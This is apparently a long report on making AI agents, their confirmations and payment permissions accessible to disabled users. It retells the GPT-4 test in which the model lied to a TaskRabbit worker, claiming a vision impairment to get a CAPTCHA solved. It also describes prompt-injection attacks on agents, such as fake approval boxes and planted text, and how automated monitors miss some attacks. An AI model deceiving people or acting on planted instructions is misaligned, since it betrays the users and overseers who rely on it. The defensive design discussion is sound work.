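Google offers app developers a more careful check, called app access risk. It reports whether other apps on the phone could be capturing the screen or controlling the device. Android Developers quotes Nubank, a Brazilian bank that tried it early, as saying that Google's signals help it protect customers. If the check finds a risk, the bank's app can ask the customer to close the other apps before she continues.

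This check also leaves verified accessibility services out of its result, even if the customer installed them from outside Google's store. Android Authority adds that the bank doesn't learn which apps caused a warning. A blind customer with a verified screen reader therefore looks the same to her bank as a customer with no such software, and she doesn't have to tell the bank that she is blind.

The exemption doesn't help people whose tools aren't verified. If the bank asked the volunteer's friend to close every app that can control her phone, she would have to close her switch software, and then she couldn't press anything. Google advises developers to combine the check with other signals and learn about their users before acting on the result. A bank that follows this advice could limit the size of a transfer instead of blocking the app.

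### GPT-4's claim to have a vision impairment

Google's exemption depends on a review of the app. People often grant exemptions more informally, because they believe someone who tells them about a disability. An early test of GPT-4 is the best-known example of an AI system exploiting that trust.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 describes tests that the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, ran before the model's release in 2023 to see whether it could get help from people. For a task involving a CAPTCHA, the model contacted a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot, since it couldn't solve the puzzle. The testers had told the model to reason out loud, and it reasoned that it should hide the truth and invent an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment that made the images hard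 to see, and the worker helped.

GPT-4 couldn't browse the web by itself, and a researcher carried out the steps for it, though people sometimes tell this story as if the model had escaped onto the internet and hired an accomplice. The model did come up with the lie, which worked because blind people really do ask sighted strangers to solve CAPTCHAs for them.

It is hard to say what the worker should have done differently. If he had demanded proof, a customer who really was blind would have had to send medical details to a stranger to get past a puzzle. Believing a false claim also did little damage, since a dishonest customer could have paid a CAPTCHA-solving service without giving any reason. Demanding proof would have made more sense if the customer had asked him to approve a bank transfer.

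### A claim, a reviewed app or medical proof

An exemption can depend on what the user says about herself, on a review of the software, or on proof of her disability. Each can fail in a different way.

| Basis | How someone could abuse it | What it costs in privacy | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's claim | Anyone can make the same claim, including a program | She reveals a disability, but no medical details | People who don't want to reveal it |
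| A reviewed app | A malicious app passes the review, or an attacker hijacks an honest one | Very little, if nobody else learns which app she uses | People whose tools nobody has reviewed |
| Medical proof | Someone forges a document, or borrows or steals a real one | She gives sensitive records to a company that could leak them | People without a diagnosis or easy access to a doctor |

Taking a user's word that they are disabled is suitable when a lie would do little harm. Accessibility cookies, which let people skip some CAPTCHAs, can work this way. Relying on the user's word to unlock the accessibility interface would be dangerous, because scammers already call people and coach them through their phone settings. Google has responded by preventing people from switching off its malware scanner during a call. If Android had a setting that said "I am disabled, allow this app", a scammer could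 tell his victim to turn it on.

Medical proof of a disability doesn't show that an app is safe. A blind woman with a valid certificate can still install malware by mistake, like anyone else. Requiring proof would also be a heavy burden for a permission she might need on her first day with a new phone. Medical proof makes more sense for rationing something scarce, such as disabled parking spaces, where the main worry is that people who don't qualify will take them.

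Reviewing the app is the best of the three options for access to a whole phone. The danger comes from the software, so Google should examine it, and the user doesn't have to prove anything. Google could improve the review by testing how well an agent resists hijacking and repeating the test after major updates. It could then admit a general-purpose agent that did well, whoever its customers were. A store might still require more supervision for payments than for reading a menu aloud, since even a good agent can fail.

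### Two missing figures

Google could settle much of this disagreement by publishing the rate of abuse among verified accessibility tools and the number of disabled people who have lost a tool they needed. It doesn't appear to have published either.

Google could measure abuse by counting the verified tools that later turned out to be malicious and the honest ones that attackers hijacked, and it should report the two counts separately. If malicious developers were getting through, Google would need to review more strictly who made each tool and what its code did. If attackers were mostly hijacking honest tools, checking that the tools were really for disabled people would do almost nothing to stop them.

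Google should then compare these rates with those for other apps that have accessibility access, adjusting for how many people use each kind. Even a rate of zero would be hard to interpret if there were only a few dozen verified tools, because criminals might not bother with them. Criminals might take more interest if Google extended the exemption to popular agents, so it would make sense to admit a few at first and watch what happened.

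Counting the people cut off is harder, because one person may account for several of the 266 million installations blocked in 2025, and Google didn't say how many of the apps were legitimate. If one in a thousand of those attempts had involved a genuine assistive tool, there would have been 266,000 such attempts, but nobody outside Google can tell whether the real share is higher or lower.

Google can't simply count everyone who uses an accessibility feature, either. In the survey that Kleidermacher and colleagues report, 78% of smartphone users in Kenya used such features, compared with 7% in Germany. Changing the text size was among the most common uses, so these figures include many people who would not notice a restriction on agents.

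A better method would be to recruit disabled people before a new restriction takes effect, record which tools they use, and check a month later what has stopped working and whether they found a replacement. The sample should include people who use switches and people with cognitive disabilities, because the easiest participants to find may be blind people who use popular screen readers, which Google has already verified. Researchers could do this without Google's help.

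## Whether disabled people may choose more risk than the default allows

A blind customer may fully understand what a confirmation protects her from and still want to switch it off. In OpenAI's browser agent, the confirmation for new websites is a default that any user can change, but the one before a payment is fixed. Depending on the confirmation, a disabled user who wants to take more risk may only have to change a setting or may need the developer to lift a limit.

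### The dignity of risk

The argument for letting disabled people choose more risk is best known as "dignity of risk", a name that comes from Perske's (1972) *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded*. The title uses a term that was standard then but is now offensive. Perske ran an association for people with intellectual disabilities in Omaha, Nebraska, and had returned from a study tour of Sweden and Denmark convinced that Americans overprotected them. He argued that ordinary danger is part of a human life, and that removing all of it damages a person's self-respect, development and reputation with other people.

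He had seen youth clubs in Stockholm whose disabled members had to find their own way home from unfamiliar parts of the city, asking strangers for directions. In Örebro, a 19-year-old with Down syndrome operated a punch press that could have crushed his hand. A nearby workshop employed 15 deaf men and boys with intellectual disabilities on heavy lathes. They couldn't hear when a machine was about to break, so the foreman let them keep the job and taught them to watch for it.

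Perske wanted people to have a "fair and prudent" share of risk, in keeping with what each could do, which is a narrower claim than the slogan suggests. He also objected to redesigning an industrial task for a disabled worker who could manage the ordinary machine as well as anyone. His argument supports a blind customer who wants the settings sighted customers already have, but it supports less strongly one who wants a setting nobody has. His evidence is thin, since he describes what he saw on a tour and gives no accident figures.

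The independent living movement took shape in the same years. Disabled activists in Berkeley, California, founded the Center for Independent Living in 1972. The movement defines independence as control over the decisions in one's life, which doesn't require doing every task unaided. A woman who hires an assistant to dress her is independent in this sense if she chooses what to wear. By that standard, an agent that does all the clicking for a switch user can make her more independent, but it can also make her less independent if it chooses which bread to buy without asking her.

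### Supported decisions under Article 12

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities turns a similar idea into law. *General comment No. 1* (2014), an official interpretation of the article by the UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, distinguishes mental capacity from legal capacity. Mental capacity is a person's skill at making decisions, which varies from person to person. Legal capacity is the ability to hold rights and duties and to act on them, for instance by signing a contract. The committee holds that poor decision-making skills never justify taking away someone's legal capacity.

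It therefore wants countries to replace substitute decision-making, such as guardianship, with supported decision-making. The comment lists three marks of a substitute system:

- It removes a person's legal capacity, even for a single decision.
- Someone else can appoint the substitute, even against the person's will.
- The substitute goes by what others consider her best interests instead of her own will and preferences.

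The original text joined these with "and", but *General comment No. 1 Corrigendum* later changed this to "or", so one of them is enough. In a supported system, a person may have a friend explain a contract or help her communicate, but she makes the decision and can refuse the help or change the helper at any time. The committee wants safeguards against helpers who use fear, threats, deception or manipulation, but those safeguards must still respect "the right to take risks and make mistakes".

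A payment confirmation that every user gets only delays the user's decision, so it is not substitute decision-making. The committee also accepts restrictions that apply to everyone on the same basis, though it counts a rule as discriminatory if its effect falls on disabled people, whatever its purpose. A developer would find it much harder to defend hiding the "always allow" setting from users who had mentioned a disability.

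The treaty binds governments, not companies, although the committee tells governments to stop private parties from interfering with these rights. The United States, home to most of the large agent developers, signed the treaty but never ratified it. Not everyone accepts the committee's reading. *Introduction and background*, a chapter published by Cambridge University Press, finds wide agreement that countries must provide support, but "significant and entrenched disagreement" about whether someone else may decide for a disabled person as a last resort. Practice also lags behind the committee's reading. In 2025 the committee was still criticising Finland for the large number of disabled people under guardianship, according to the International Disability Alliance (2025).

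### Thieves, scammers and helpers

Supporters of firm limits can point to official fraud figures for England and Wales. In the year to March 2025, disabled people had higher odds of being victims than non-disabled people, even after the Office for National Statistics adjusted for age, income, education and other differences. South West Londoner's *Disabled people are more likely to become fraud victims, new report shows* puts the gap at nearly 50%. But the offender and the victim had no contact in 79% of all frauds, so most fraud probably didn't depend on the victim agreeing to anything.

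*Targeting scams* (2026), from Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre, records 15,938 reports from people with disability in 2025. Of those people, 1,962 had lost money, a total of A$18.8 million. Their median loss was A$1,000, compared with A$400 for everyone who reported a loss to the same service. These figures leave out the many victims who don't report.

Romance scams took A$6.6 million of that money and investment scams another A$5.0 million, together more than 60% of the losses. Asking the user to confirm a payment is a weak defence against either. Someone who believes she is sending money to a boyfriend will approve the payment when her agent asks. The figures show that disabled people need protection from fraud, but they are poor evidence that confirmations provide it.

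Other victims know the person who exploits them. Abubakar (2023), in *Exploring the Intersection between Cognitive Impairment and Exploitation in England*, notes that exploitation is more likely when someone's condition means she needs help with personal care, money or socialising. American adult protective services, the state agencies that investigate abuse of older and disabled adults, looked into the cases of 876,236 people in the year to September 2023. The Administration for Community Living's *Adult Maltreatment Report 2023* found allegations of exploitation in 23.7% of investigations. Some of these agencies investigate only people in a trusted or continuing relationship with the victim and leave telephone scams to the police, so the figures lean towards relatives and carers. In Illinois, financial exploitation was the most frequently reported kind of mistreatment in 2024, at about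 25%, according to the Illinois Department on Aging's *What is abuse, neglect, exploitation & self-neglect?*

English councils concluded 166,170 enquiries into suspected abuse or neglect of adults in 2023–24, and 29,700 of them involved financial or material abuse, Bracknell News reported. The Nuffield Trust's *Cause for alarm* reports that, across all kinds of abuse, most risks in such cases come from people the victim knows. Councils opened 185,270 enquiries the following year, and slightly over half of the risks in concluded cases arose in the person's own home, according to *Safeguarding adults, England, 2024 to 2025*. Many of the adults in both countries' figures are old, and the totals don't count younger disabled people separately.

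These numbers complicate the argument for protection. If a bank's website blocks a disabled woman's agent, she may have to give her password to a nephew. This avoids the risk of prompt injection, but the nephew could misuse her account. Anyone who wants to keep her from using an agent should compare its risks with those of the help she would use instead.

#### When other people pay for her choice

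The dignity of risk doesn't entitle anyone to put other people's money at risk. Suppose a hijacked agent emails a woman's customers from her own account and tells them to pay future invoices into a new bank account. They trust the message because it comes from her address. Australians lost A$166.8 million in 2025 to payment redirection scams, in which criminals get people to send money to the wrong account. The National Anti-Scam Centre's figures don't show how many cases began with a stolen email account, and possibly none of them involved an agent. But an agent that can read her email and send messages without asking would be well suited to this kind of scam.

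A customer who turns off confirmations may be risking the money of a third party, her bank, as well as her own. In England and Wales, victims of bank and credit account fraud who lost money got all of it back 85% of the time, compared with 48% for consumer and retail fraud. It is unclear whether a bank would treat a hijacked agent's payment as fraud or as a payment she had authorised by leaving the agent in charge, so she can't yet judge the risk properly.

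### How disabled people already share their secrets

Many disabled people already let someone else read their letters or handle their money. For *Cooperative Privacy and Security* (2019), Hayes, Kaushik and colleagues observed and then interviewed five blind or low-vision adults and three of their "allies" (a friend, a mother and a wife) in the northeastern United States. The 13 observation sessions lasted two to eight hours each and took place at home, at work and on errands.

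A retired doctor who was blind and hard of hearing shared his email and banking passwords with his wife. She had needed them to pay the bills while he was unconscious after the accident that blinded him. She also held his power of attorney, but one organisation refused to give her information over the phone because its rules required staff to give it to him. He couldn't write it down, and they argued until the organisation gave in.

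A blind student asked his mobility trainer, whose job was to teach him routes, to read his post. One letter the trainer opened contained a cheque. The student wasn't worried, because "they are not reading without me telling them". At a crowded, cash-only shop, a friend took the money from the student's wallet before being asked, to keep the queue moving. The friend had in effect skipped a confirmation, but the student still trusted him.

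People didn't trust every ally with everything. A divorced woman with low vision let her daughter help with forms, except those that asked for her salary, in case the girl accidentally told her father. The woman also photographed her credit cards to enlarge the numbers, deleted the pictures at once, and worried that copies remained online. She did this despite knowing it was unsafe because it let her buy things without help. Another participant declined to have his wife join the study because he wanted to be as independent as possible.

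Hayes and colleagues conclude that people often manage security together, while most security tools are designed for one person acting alone. The study included only five people, too few to show how common their habits are, and all of them knew that researchers were watching. It is still valuable here because it shows disabled adults weighing privacy against independence case by case, which a developer can't do for them with a single default.

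Earlier work had suggested that the main worry was strangers. Ahmed, Hoyle and colleagues studied 14 people for *Privacy Concerns and Behaviors of People with Visual Impairments*. Hayes and colleagues cite that paper for the finding that people feel comfortable asking someone they know for help. The divorced mother is an exception, since a stranger would have had no reason to tell her former husband.

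Many people with visual impairments get help from strangers. Akter, of Indiana University, estimated in slides for a 2020 security conference that more than 100,000 used human-assisted services. Be My Eyes connects a blind person's phone camera to a sighted volunteer, and Aira connects it to a paid visual interpreter. Either helper could read a bank letter aloud, though the figure doesn't show how often people ask for this. Such help now extends to the checks themselves. *Inclusive Privacy and Security for People with Visual Impairments (PVI)*, by Wang, Das and colleagues, describes WebAlly, a tool that lets a blind user hand a CAPTCHA to another person.

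### An agent compared with a human helper

| | Relative or friend | Volunteer or interpreter on a video call | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | May tell people she knows | A stranger sees whatever the camera shows | The developer's computers may process or keep her data |
| Availability | When he is free and willing | When someone answers | At any hour, on sites and apps that admit it |
| Accountability | She can confront him, unless she depends on him too much | The service can remove him, but she may not know who he was | She has to seek redress from a company or her bank |
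| Error | Misreads or forgets, but may notice that something is odd | Sees only part of the situation | May misread a page, report false success or obey a stranger's text |

An agent would suit the divorced mother's scholarship form, because it wouldn't tell her former husband about it. It would suit the student at the bank less well, because the teller there recognised him and helped him deposit the cheque. She could presumably also have noticed if a stranger had tried to cash it.

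Agents are weakest on accountability. The risks of prosecution and of losing his family's trust discourage a nephew from stealing from his aunt, but they don't restrain software. The developer has a reputation to protect and may face lawsuits, but a customer who has lost $90 is unlikely to sue. However, an agent usually leaves a record of what it did, unlike a helper who takes an extra $20 from a wallet.

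A malicious instruction planted on a web page could reach every agent that reads it, whereas a dishonest carer can rob only the few people he works for. Developers therefore have good reason to set some limits centrally, such as pausing everyone's payments during an attack, because individual users can't see it spreading to thousands of others. The risk of such attacks is a much weaker reason to make a disabled woman approve her groceries every week.

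### Three people who might switch confirmations off

#### A blind accountant

A blind accountant who understands prompt injection might want her agent to buy groceries and train tickets without asking. Confirmations take her longer than they take a sighted colleague and may catch fewer mistakes. She can afford to lose $80. Refusing her this setting would be the kind of overprotection Perske described, particularly if sighted users could have it.

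Her consent can't remove the confirmation before an agent sends out her clients' tax records, because they haven't agreed to let it do that unchecked. She also needs a way to find out what she has given up, since an agent that never asks would hide even more choices than the one in Peng and colleagues' diary study. A screen-reader-accessible record of each purchase and the options the agent passed over would let her change her mind later.

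#### A man with a supporter

A man with an intellectual disability wants the same setting for his weekly shopping, and his sister helps him with money. She could lock the confirmations on with a password because she thinks that is best for him. That would be informal substitute decision-making, which the committee wants countries to combat along with the legal kind. She could instead explain what might go wrong, practise with him, and leave the choice to him.

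The Swedish programmes offer a way to practise taking risks. One boarding school let residents live in a city apartment for a weekend and then come back to discuss how it had gone. Similarly, the man could let his agent spend up to $20 at one shop for a month, then go through the orders with his sister. If the agent had bought six jars of pickled beetroot, he might turn the confirmations back on, or leave them off if he was happy with the purchase.

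The developer shouldn't ask him for a diagnosis or a test of his mental capacity before offering the setting. The committee rejects such tests as a condition for support, and a software company is poorly suited to run one. The developer can instead ask every user a plain question about the risk and offer a low limit at first.

His sister's position becomes much harder if he wants to send his savings to a woman he has met online. Supporters of Article 12 disagree about whether anyone may stop him as a last resort. Having the agent ask him to confirm the transfer won't settle it, because he will say yes. Delaying very large transfers for all customers would give his sister time to talk to him without taking the decision away from him.

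#### A woman whose carer holds the phone

Suppose a woman can't operate her phone at all, so a paid carer who knows the passcode does it for her. If he turns off the confirmations, the company will record the change as hers, and the agent can then spend her money without showing anything on the screen. The argument from self-determination fails here because she didn't make the choice.

But leaving the confirmations on hardly protects her, since the carer can press "Approve". A fingerprint or face check may not help either if he can hold the phone up to her. A second person's approval works only if the carer isn't that person. She needs notice of the spending to reach her, or someone she chose, by a route he doesn't control. The committee's comment similarly requires countries to give outsiders a way to challenge a supporter who ignores the person's wishes.

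No published study appears to have examined agents on devices that carers control. The closest evidence comes from a participant in Hayes and colleagues' study, a woman who was blind and had bipolar disorder and a learning disability. She relied on her mother for email and banking. Her mother said she believed in her daughter's "complete right to privacy", but once drove her to meet a man from a dating site and wouldn't let her out of the car because he looked suspicious. The daughter also avoided having male friends because she couldn't hide their messages from her boyfriend. Nobody in that account was stealing from her, but other people's access to her phone and transport affected whom she could see.

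An agent could also reduce a carer's control. If the woman could operate one by voice, she could check her bank balance or write to a friend while he was out of the room. Banning agents from her phone to protect her would remove that option and leave the carer's access in place.

### What evidence can settle

Part of this dispute is factual. Nobody has published how much money confirmations save disabled users, how many would turn them off, or how an agent's losses compare with a human helper's. A developer could let disabled volunteers switch confirmations off, follow them for a year, and count the wrong orders, the thefts and the hours saved. Researchers would need thousands of volunteers to detect rare thefts, and would need to interview them in private, because a carer who is stealing from a volunteer might otherwise answer for them.

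Even with good figures, people would disagree about how much inconvenience most users should accept to protect a few from losses. That is a question of values, which no experiment can settle. Suppose 10,000 people turned confirmations off, each saved ten hours a year, and four lost $5,000 each. Some readers will see 100,000 hours gained for $20,000. Others will ask whether the four understood the risk and could still pay their rent.

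It also cannot show whether an adult may make a choice that everyone around her considers foolish. Anna Hemmings, who heads an association of English social care directors, told Bracknell News that some people "choose and have the right to live in a way which presents risks". Companies already let some of their customers choose more risk. Anthropic, for instance, lets programmers run Claude Code with its permission checks off. A developer that refused a switch user the same freedom when an agent orders her groceries would need to give a reason unrelated to her disability, such as harm to other people.

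## Designs for accessible and less frequent confirmations

A switch user who finds confirmations exhausting shouldn't have to choose between answering every one and turning them all off. Her agent could ask for approval once in advance, ask only about steps that could do serious damage, or go ahead after a delay that gives her time to object. Researchers have tested hardly any of these designs with disabled people, so the case for them is based mostly on reasoning about how they work.

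### Approving a plan in advance

In the older side panel of Claude in Chrome, Claude drafts a plan listing the websites it will use and its approach to the task. The user approves the plan or asks for changes. According to Anthropic, Claude then works on its own within the plan, but still asks before visiting an unlisted site or doing something sensitive, such as downloading a file.

Asking the user to approve a plan before the agent acts catches misunderstandings early and makes it harder for a hijacked agent to visit a site the user never chose. A switch user makes one selection instead of a dozen, and a screen reader user can review the plan before the page changes. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than single commands, although Anthropic doesn't report separate figures for disabled users.

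A plan can't cover what the agent hasn't discovered yet, such as the shop being out of oat milk. It also does little against an attack on an approved site, where a planted product review could get the agent to buy the wrong thing. An eight-step plan may also be too much for someone who has trouble keeping several things in mind.

The newer side panel has no such plan. When Claude asks about an action there, the user can choose "Allow all for this website", which would spare a switch user most of the later prompts.

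### Standing permission

Suppose a customer lets her agent spend up to $80 a week at her usual shop for the next four weeks. Those limits have to be stored somewhere the agent can't change them. If they exist only in its instructions, an attacker who hijacks the agent can override them.

*Process payment credentials from an agent*, by the payments company Stripe, describes one way to enforce such limits. An agent gives a seller a token in place of a card number. The token works only for that seller, up to a maximum amount and until a set time, and the agent can cancel it. But the agent also sets these limits, normally to match a single order, so the token doesn't record what the customer agreed to.

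AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for payments by agents, adds her agreement:

1. The agent drafts the limits, and the customer approves them on a screen that no AI model controls.
2. The software behind that screen signs the limits cryptographically, so that nobody can alter them unnoticed.
3. The agent later fills a basket and sends the signed limits with the order.
4. The shop and the payment provider each check the order against the limits with ordinary code, which planted text can't talk round.
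5. If the order doesn't clearly fit, the shop can return an error that brings the customer back to approve it herself, as AP2 describes in its examples.

The limits can cover shops, items, a budget, a range of dates and how often the agent may buy, according to a summary by the company Eco. AP2 relies partly on the agent not to place several orders under one approval. A hijacked agent might place them anyway, so the payment provider should keep its own running total.

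A standing permission would help most with routine purchases by people who are slow to answer prompts or can't be at the computer at the right moment. It stops large thefts and purchases from unfamiliar shops, but not bad purchases within its limits. OpenAI's Operator once spent $31 on a dozen eggs for a newspaper columnist, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. An $80 limit would have allowed that. A rule that the agent must ask if an item costs much more than last time would have caught it, but only if the agent had an earlier price to compare.

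AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task. That is sensible for a single purchase, but a grocery permission that expired every week would save a switch user no effort if she had to renew it as often as she used to approve an order. A month seems a reasonable compromise. Link, Stripe's digital wallet, already lets customers choose between approving each purchase and approving a budget, according to its page *Give your agent a wallet you control*. None of these companies reports testing its permissions with disabled people.

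### Asking only about irreversible or unusual actions

OpenAI's browser agent already works roughly this way. But a blind customer can't undo a mistake she doesn't know about, so her agent should also tell her about any change to the basket before payment.

An agent that asks for confirmation only when an action is unusual would still catch many of the attacks that matter. A thief gains nothing from having a woman's usual groceries delivered to her usual address, so the agent could let those orders through and ask about a new address, a new shop or a much higher total. This approach doesn't work until the agent has a history to compare with, and it misses thefts small enough to look normal. It also requires someone to keep a record of what she buys.

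Google uses a cruder rule for some sites. In *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, Parker (2025) writes that the browser checks a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and asks the user before the agent opens one. A fixed list is hard to manipulate, but a blind customer who only wants to hear her balance gets the same question as one who is about to send money.

### Letting software screen the rest

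In Chrome, a second AI model, the "critic", also compares each action with the user's goal and can veto it. The critic receives a description of the action but not the contents of the page, so an attacker can't reach it directly with planted text. It would probably veto a transfer to a stranger during a grocery order, but not the purchase of almond milk for a user who hates it, because it has no information about her tastes.

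Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code was far better than the company's paid testers at spotting dangerous commands. Among real coding sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated screening. Users chose their own mode, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap. Even after Anthropic strengthened the check, it missed 7% of the attacks that the safety company Apollo Research had designed to get past it.

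Screening helps everyone who finds it tiring to answer prompts, because it takes no effort from the user when it works. It helps less when it repeatedly blocks actions, because Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. An agent designed for switch users could instead save its progress and ask one question about what to do next.

### A delay with a chance to undo

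An agent can announce an action and carry it out later unless the user objects. It might hold a finished email for ten minutes, or place an order that the shop lets the user cancel until the evening. A switch user would then have to press something only when the agent was wrong.

The protection depends on her noticing the announcement, so delays and the spoken statements that Shin and colleagues recommend both suit groceries better than bank transfers. The agent could also send the notice to her phone and keep it there until she reads it.

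A short delay that lets users undo an action is also a time limit. WCAG allows time limits if, for instance, the site warns users and gives them at least 20 seconds to ask for more time. A switch user who waits 40 seconds for the highlight to reach the right button would be too late to ask. She should be able to set the delay herself, and the "Undo" button should be among the first items her switch reaches.

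Peng and colleagues suggested something similar after interviewing blind and low-vision users, who often couldn't tell whether the agent had succeeded. The agent would announce "Page numbers added" and ask whether to accept or undo the change. Their trial of Morae, the agent that pauses when the user has a choice to make, didn't test this. They also describe CowPilot, an earlier agent that pauses between steps so that users can intervene, but note that such research generally assumes users can see what the agent is doing. Undo windows therefore remain untested with most disabled users.

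### Approval by a trusted contact

A user could name a relative or friend who must also approve certain actions. For a payment, the agent would send that person the amount, the recipient and the reason, and wait for an answer. The second person might notice a wrong account number that the user couldn't see, or recognise an investment scam that the user would have approved.

Requiring a second person to approve an agent's actions suits rare and expensive ones. An approver who had to confirm a disabled user's groceries every week would learn everything she buys and probably stop reading the requests by the second month. The approver may also be asleep when she needs a train ticket, or may be stealing from her.

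A contact who can veto a disabled user's payments can take over her decisions. She would keep control if the contact could only advise her and large payments went ahead a day later if she still wanted them. She should be able to replace the contact without his consent. A scammer could coach her to do so, but delaying the change by a few days would make that harder. Nobody appears to have published a test of this arrangement with disabled users.

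### What an accessible confirmation needs

However rarely an agent asks, the user has to be able to understand the question and answer it. The prompt should present its contents in the same order every time, so that a listener learns where to find the price:

1. **What changed:** "Your shop has no oat milk."
2. **Cost:** "The rest of the order comes to $74.90."
3. **Alternatives:** "Soya milk, $3.50. Almond milk, $3.20, contains nuts. Or leave it out."
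4. **The choices:** one clearly named button for each alternative, and one to stop the order.

Confirmation prompts should use plain wording. "Pay $78.40 to your usual shop?" is easier to understand than "Authorize this consequential action?", especially for someone with a cognitive disability. They may also need to be asked one question at a time, with a button that explains it in other words. The prompt must also work with whatever they use to operate the computer.

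| How she operates the computer | What the prompt needs |
|---|---|
| Keyboard | She can reach every button with the Tab key, and Escape closes the prompt without approving anything |
| Speech from a screen reader | The screen reader announces the prompt and can repeat any line |
| Voice commands | Each button has a different name that she can say, such as "Choose soya" |
| Braille display | The text stays until she dismisses it, with the important words first, because a display may show only 40 characters at a time |
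| Switch | The highlight goes straight to the prompt's few buttons instead of working through the whole page |

A prompt that appears suddenly can also receive a key press meant for something else. If a blind user presses Enter while typing, just as the prompt opens, she could approve a payment she doesn't know about. The prompt should therefore open with the keyboard focus (where the next key press takes effect) on its text, not on "Approve". For a switch user, the highlight should start on a harmless item and pause there briefly.

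Once a screen reader user answers a confirmation prompt, the focus should return to where she was. If that part of the page is gone, the focus should move to the nearest heading and the screen reader should announce where she is. If the prompt sends her back to the top of the page, she has to listen to the menus again.

A confirmation prompt should wait as long as the user needs. In an example in Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, the agent checks up to 300 times, apparently every two seconds, whether the customer has approved a purchase, so the customer has about ten minutes to respond. That is plenty of time for most people, but not for someone who has to wait for a carer to bring their phone. When time runs out, the agent should keep the basket and let the customer resume later.

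Researchers have tried some of these features with blind people. *Touching or Chatting* (2026) tested and revised a chat website with a blind co-author. The site has the screen reader announce changes such as "AI is thinking", labels each message with who wrote it, marks messages as headings so users can jump between them, and keeps users' place when new text appears. The users Chen and colleagues consulted about AskEase wanted actions listed one per line, so they could skim by line or check letter by letter. In a later trial with 12 screen reader users, AskEase improved task completion and reduced effort, though it never asks for approval.

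Morae comes closest to a confirmation design that has been tested with users. Its form has labelled fields and headings, and gives the default values Morae will use if the user doesn't choose others. Morae also plays a separate sound when an action succeeds. Its ten testers rated their awareness of results at 6.4 out of 7, compared with 4.6 for Operator. One asked for adjustable sounds and another for vibration, which a deafblind user would need. No equivalent test covers switch users or people with cognitive disabilities.

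### A prompt that a web page cannot imitate

Suppose a recipe page displays a box with the words "Your assistant needs your approval" and a field for the user's card security code. A sighted user might notice that the box is part of the page and not the browser, but a screen reader may read both in the same voice. The page can also copy the agent's wording exactly and play a recording of its alert tone, so a special sound isn't enough to show that a request is genuine.

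To prevent a web page from faking the agent's prompt, the browser would have to show the real prompt outside the page and identify it as the browser's own through the accessibility interface. The screen reader would have to pass that information on in a way no page can copy. A reserved key command could always jump to the agent's real prompt, or announce that there isn't one. The page would never receive the key press, so it couldn't respond with a fake. A braille display could mark the prompt in cells set aside for status information, and switch software could put it in its own menu. These proposals are untested and would need browser and screen reader makers to agree on a common signal.

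The agent must make the same distinction, or a line on a page reading "The user has approved this" could fool it. AP2 deals with that by requiring a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software, to show the request and collect the answer. The shop also signs the basket's contents, and the trusted surface can show the signed version. This would help with the mismatches Zhou and colleagues found between an agent's reports and its actions, but not if the shop were dishonest.

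A separate app can also keep the page out of the confirmation. Hill explains in *Giving agents the ability to pay* that Link sends customers a notification, which they can answer on the web or in Link's app. The request can include the shop, the items and the total. But a blind customer doing the task on the same phone has much the same trouble as with Amazon's text-message link.

Link accepts only biometric approval for a purchase, such as a fingerprint or face check, so that only a person can approve it. This has some justification, because software that controls a user's phone could type a password. But it shuts out anyone who can't hold a finger on the sensor or keep their face in front of the camera. A physical security key, or a button connected to the phone that software can't press, might give these users another way to prove that a person is there.

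### Takeover without operating the page

Takeover is the hardest check to make accessible, because the agent gives the user back the page she couldn't operate. Her screen reader may not be able to read the page at all if it is in a remote browser like Operator's. Takeover can fail even without that problem. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* describes a trial the day after launch in which some takeover screens froze and some login panels never appeared. Takeover worked better for the reviewer on an iPhone, but getting through a CAPTCHA still took several attempts.

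Most takeovers are for signing in, and a blind user can often do that without touching the page. OpenAI's secure sign-in form hides the password from the AI model, and if the form has proper labels, she can fill it in like any other form. OpenAI also offers a preview of the site's login page so users can check for phishing. A picture would not help her, so she needs to hear the site's address and whether it matches the one she used last time. OpenAI doesn't report testing the form with disabled people.

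*What Does WCAG 2.2 Allow for Logins and CAPTCHAs?* (Kapur, 2026) discusses password managers, one-time codes and passkeys as ways to make logins accessible. These methods suit different users and have different weaknesses when an agent is involved.

A password manager can fill in the login after the user approves it, which helps people with memory loss and people who use switch devices. In Chrome, the agent's model has no direct access to the stored passwords. But if an attacker has already hijacked the agent, the user's approval gives the hijacked agent access to the account.

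A **one-time code** adds protection if someone has stolen her password, but she has to find the code and copy it in time. Her phone could let her send it to the login form with one press. Letting the agent read the code from her email would be even easier, but an agent that can read every code could be tricked into opening other accounts.

A **passkey** replaces the password with a secret key stored on her phone or computer. The website sends a challenge, she unlocks the device with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device signs the challenge. It signs only for the website's real address, so she doesn't have to spot a fake page visually. This is probably the best method for many blind users and for people who can't remember passwords. Passkeys are awkward with a cloud browser, because using a phone's passkey on another computer usually means scanning a QR code with the two devices close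 together. An agent running in her own browser avoids that step.

A disabled user has to sign in less often if the agent stays signed in to websites. A MacStories reviewer could sign in on a phone and then continue on a Mac. But the agent also keeps that access if someone hijacks it, so the user needs a simple list of the sites where it is signed in and a button to sign out of each.

Some takeovers are for tasks other than signing in, such as choosing a seat on a map. The agent could turn the map into a list of free seats with prices, as Morae does with products. If that fails, the user should get the live page in their own browser, with their own screen reader or switch software. The agent should also tell them which field it couldn't complete.

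### The grocery order under a standing permission

With these changes, the blind customer who reorders her groceries gives her agent permission to spend up to $80 a week at her usual shop for 28 days, with delivery only to her home. This is how the agent's own three stops would change:

| The agent's stop | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| Permission for the site | It disappears, because the standing permission names the shop |
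| A substitution to choose | It remains, unless she has given a rule such as "leave it out" |
| Approval of the purchase | It disappears for ordinary orders, and returns for a total above $80, a new address or an unusual price |

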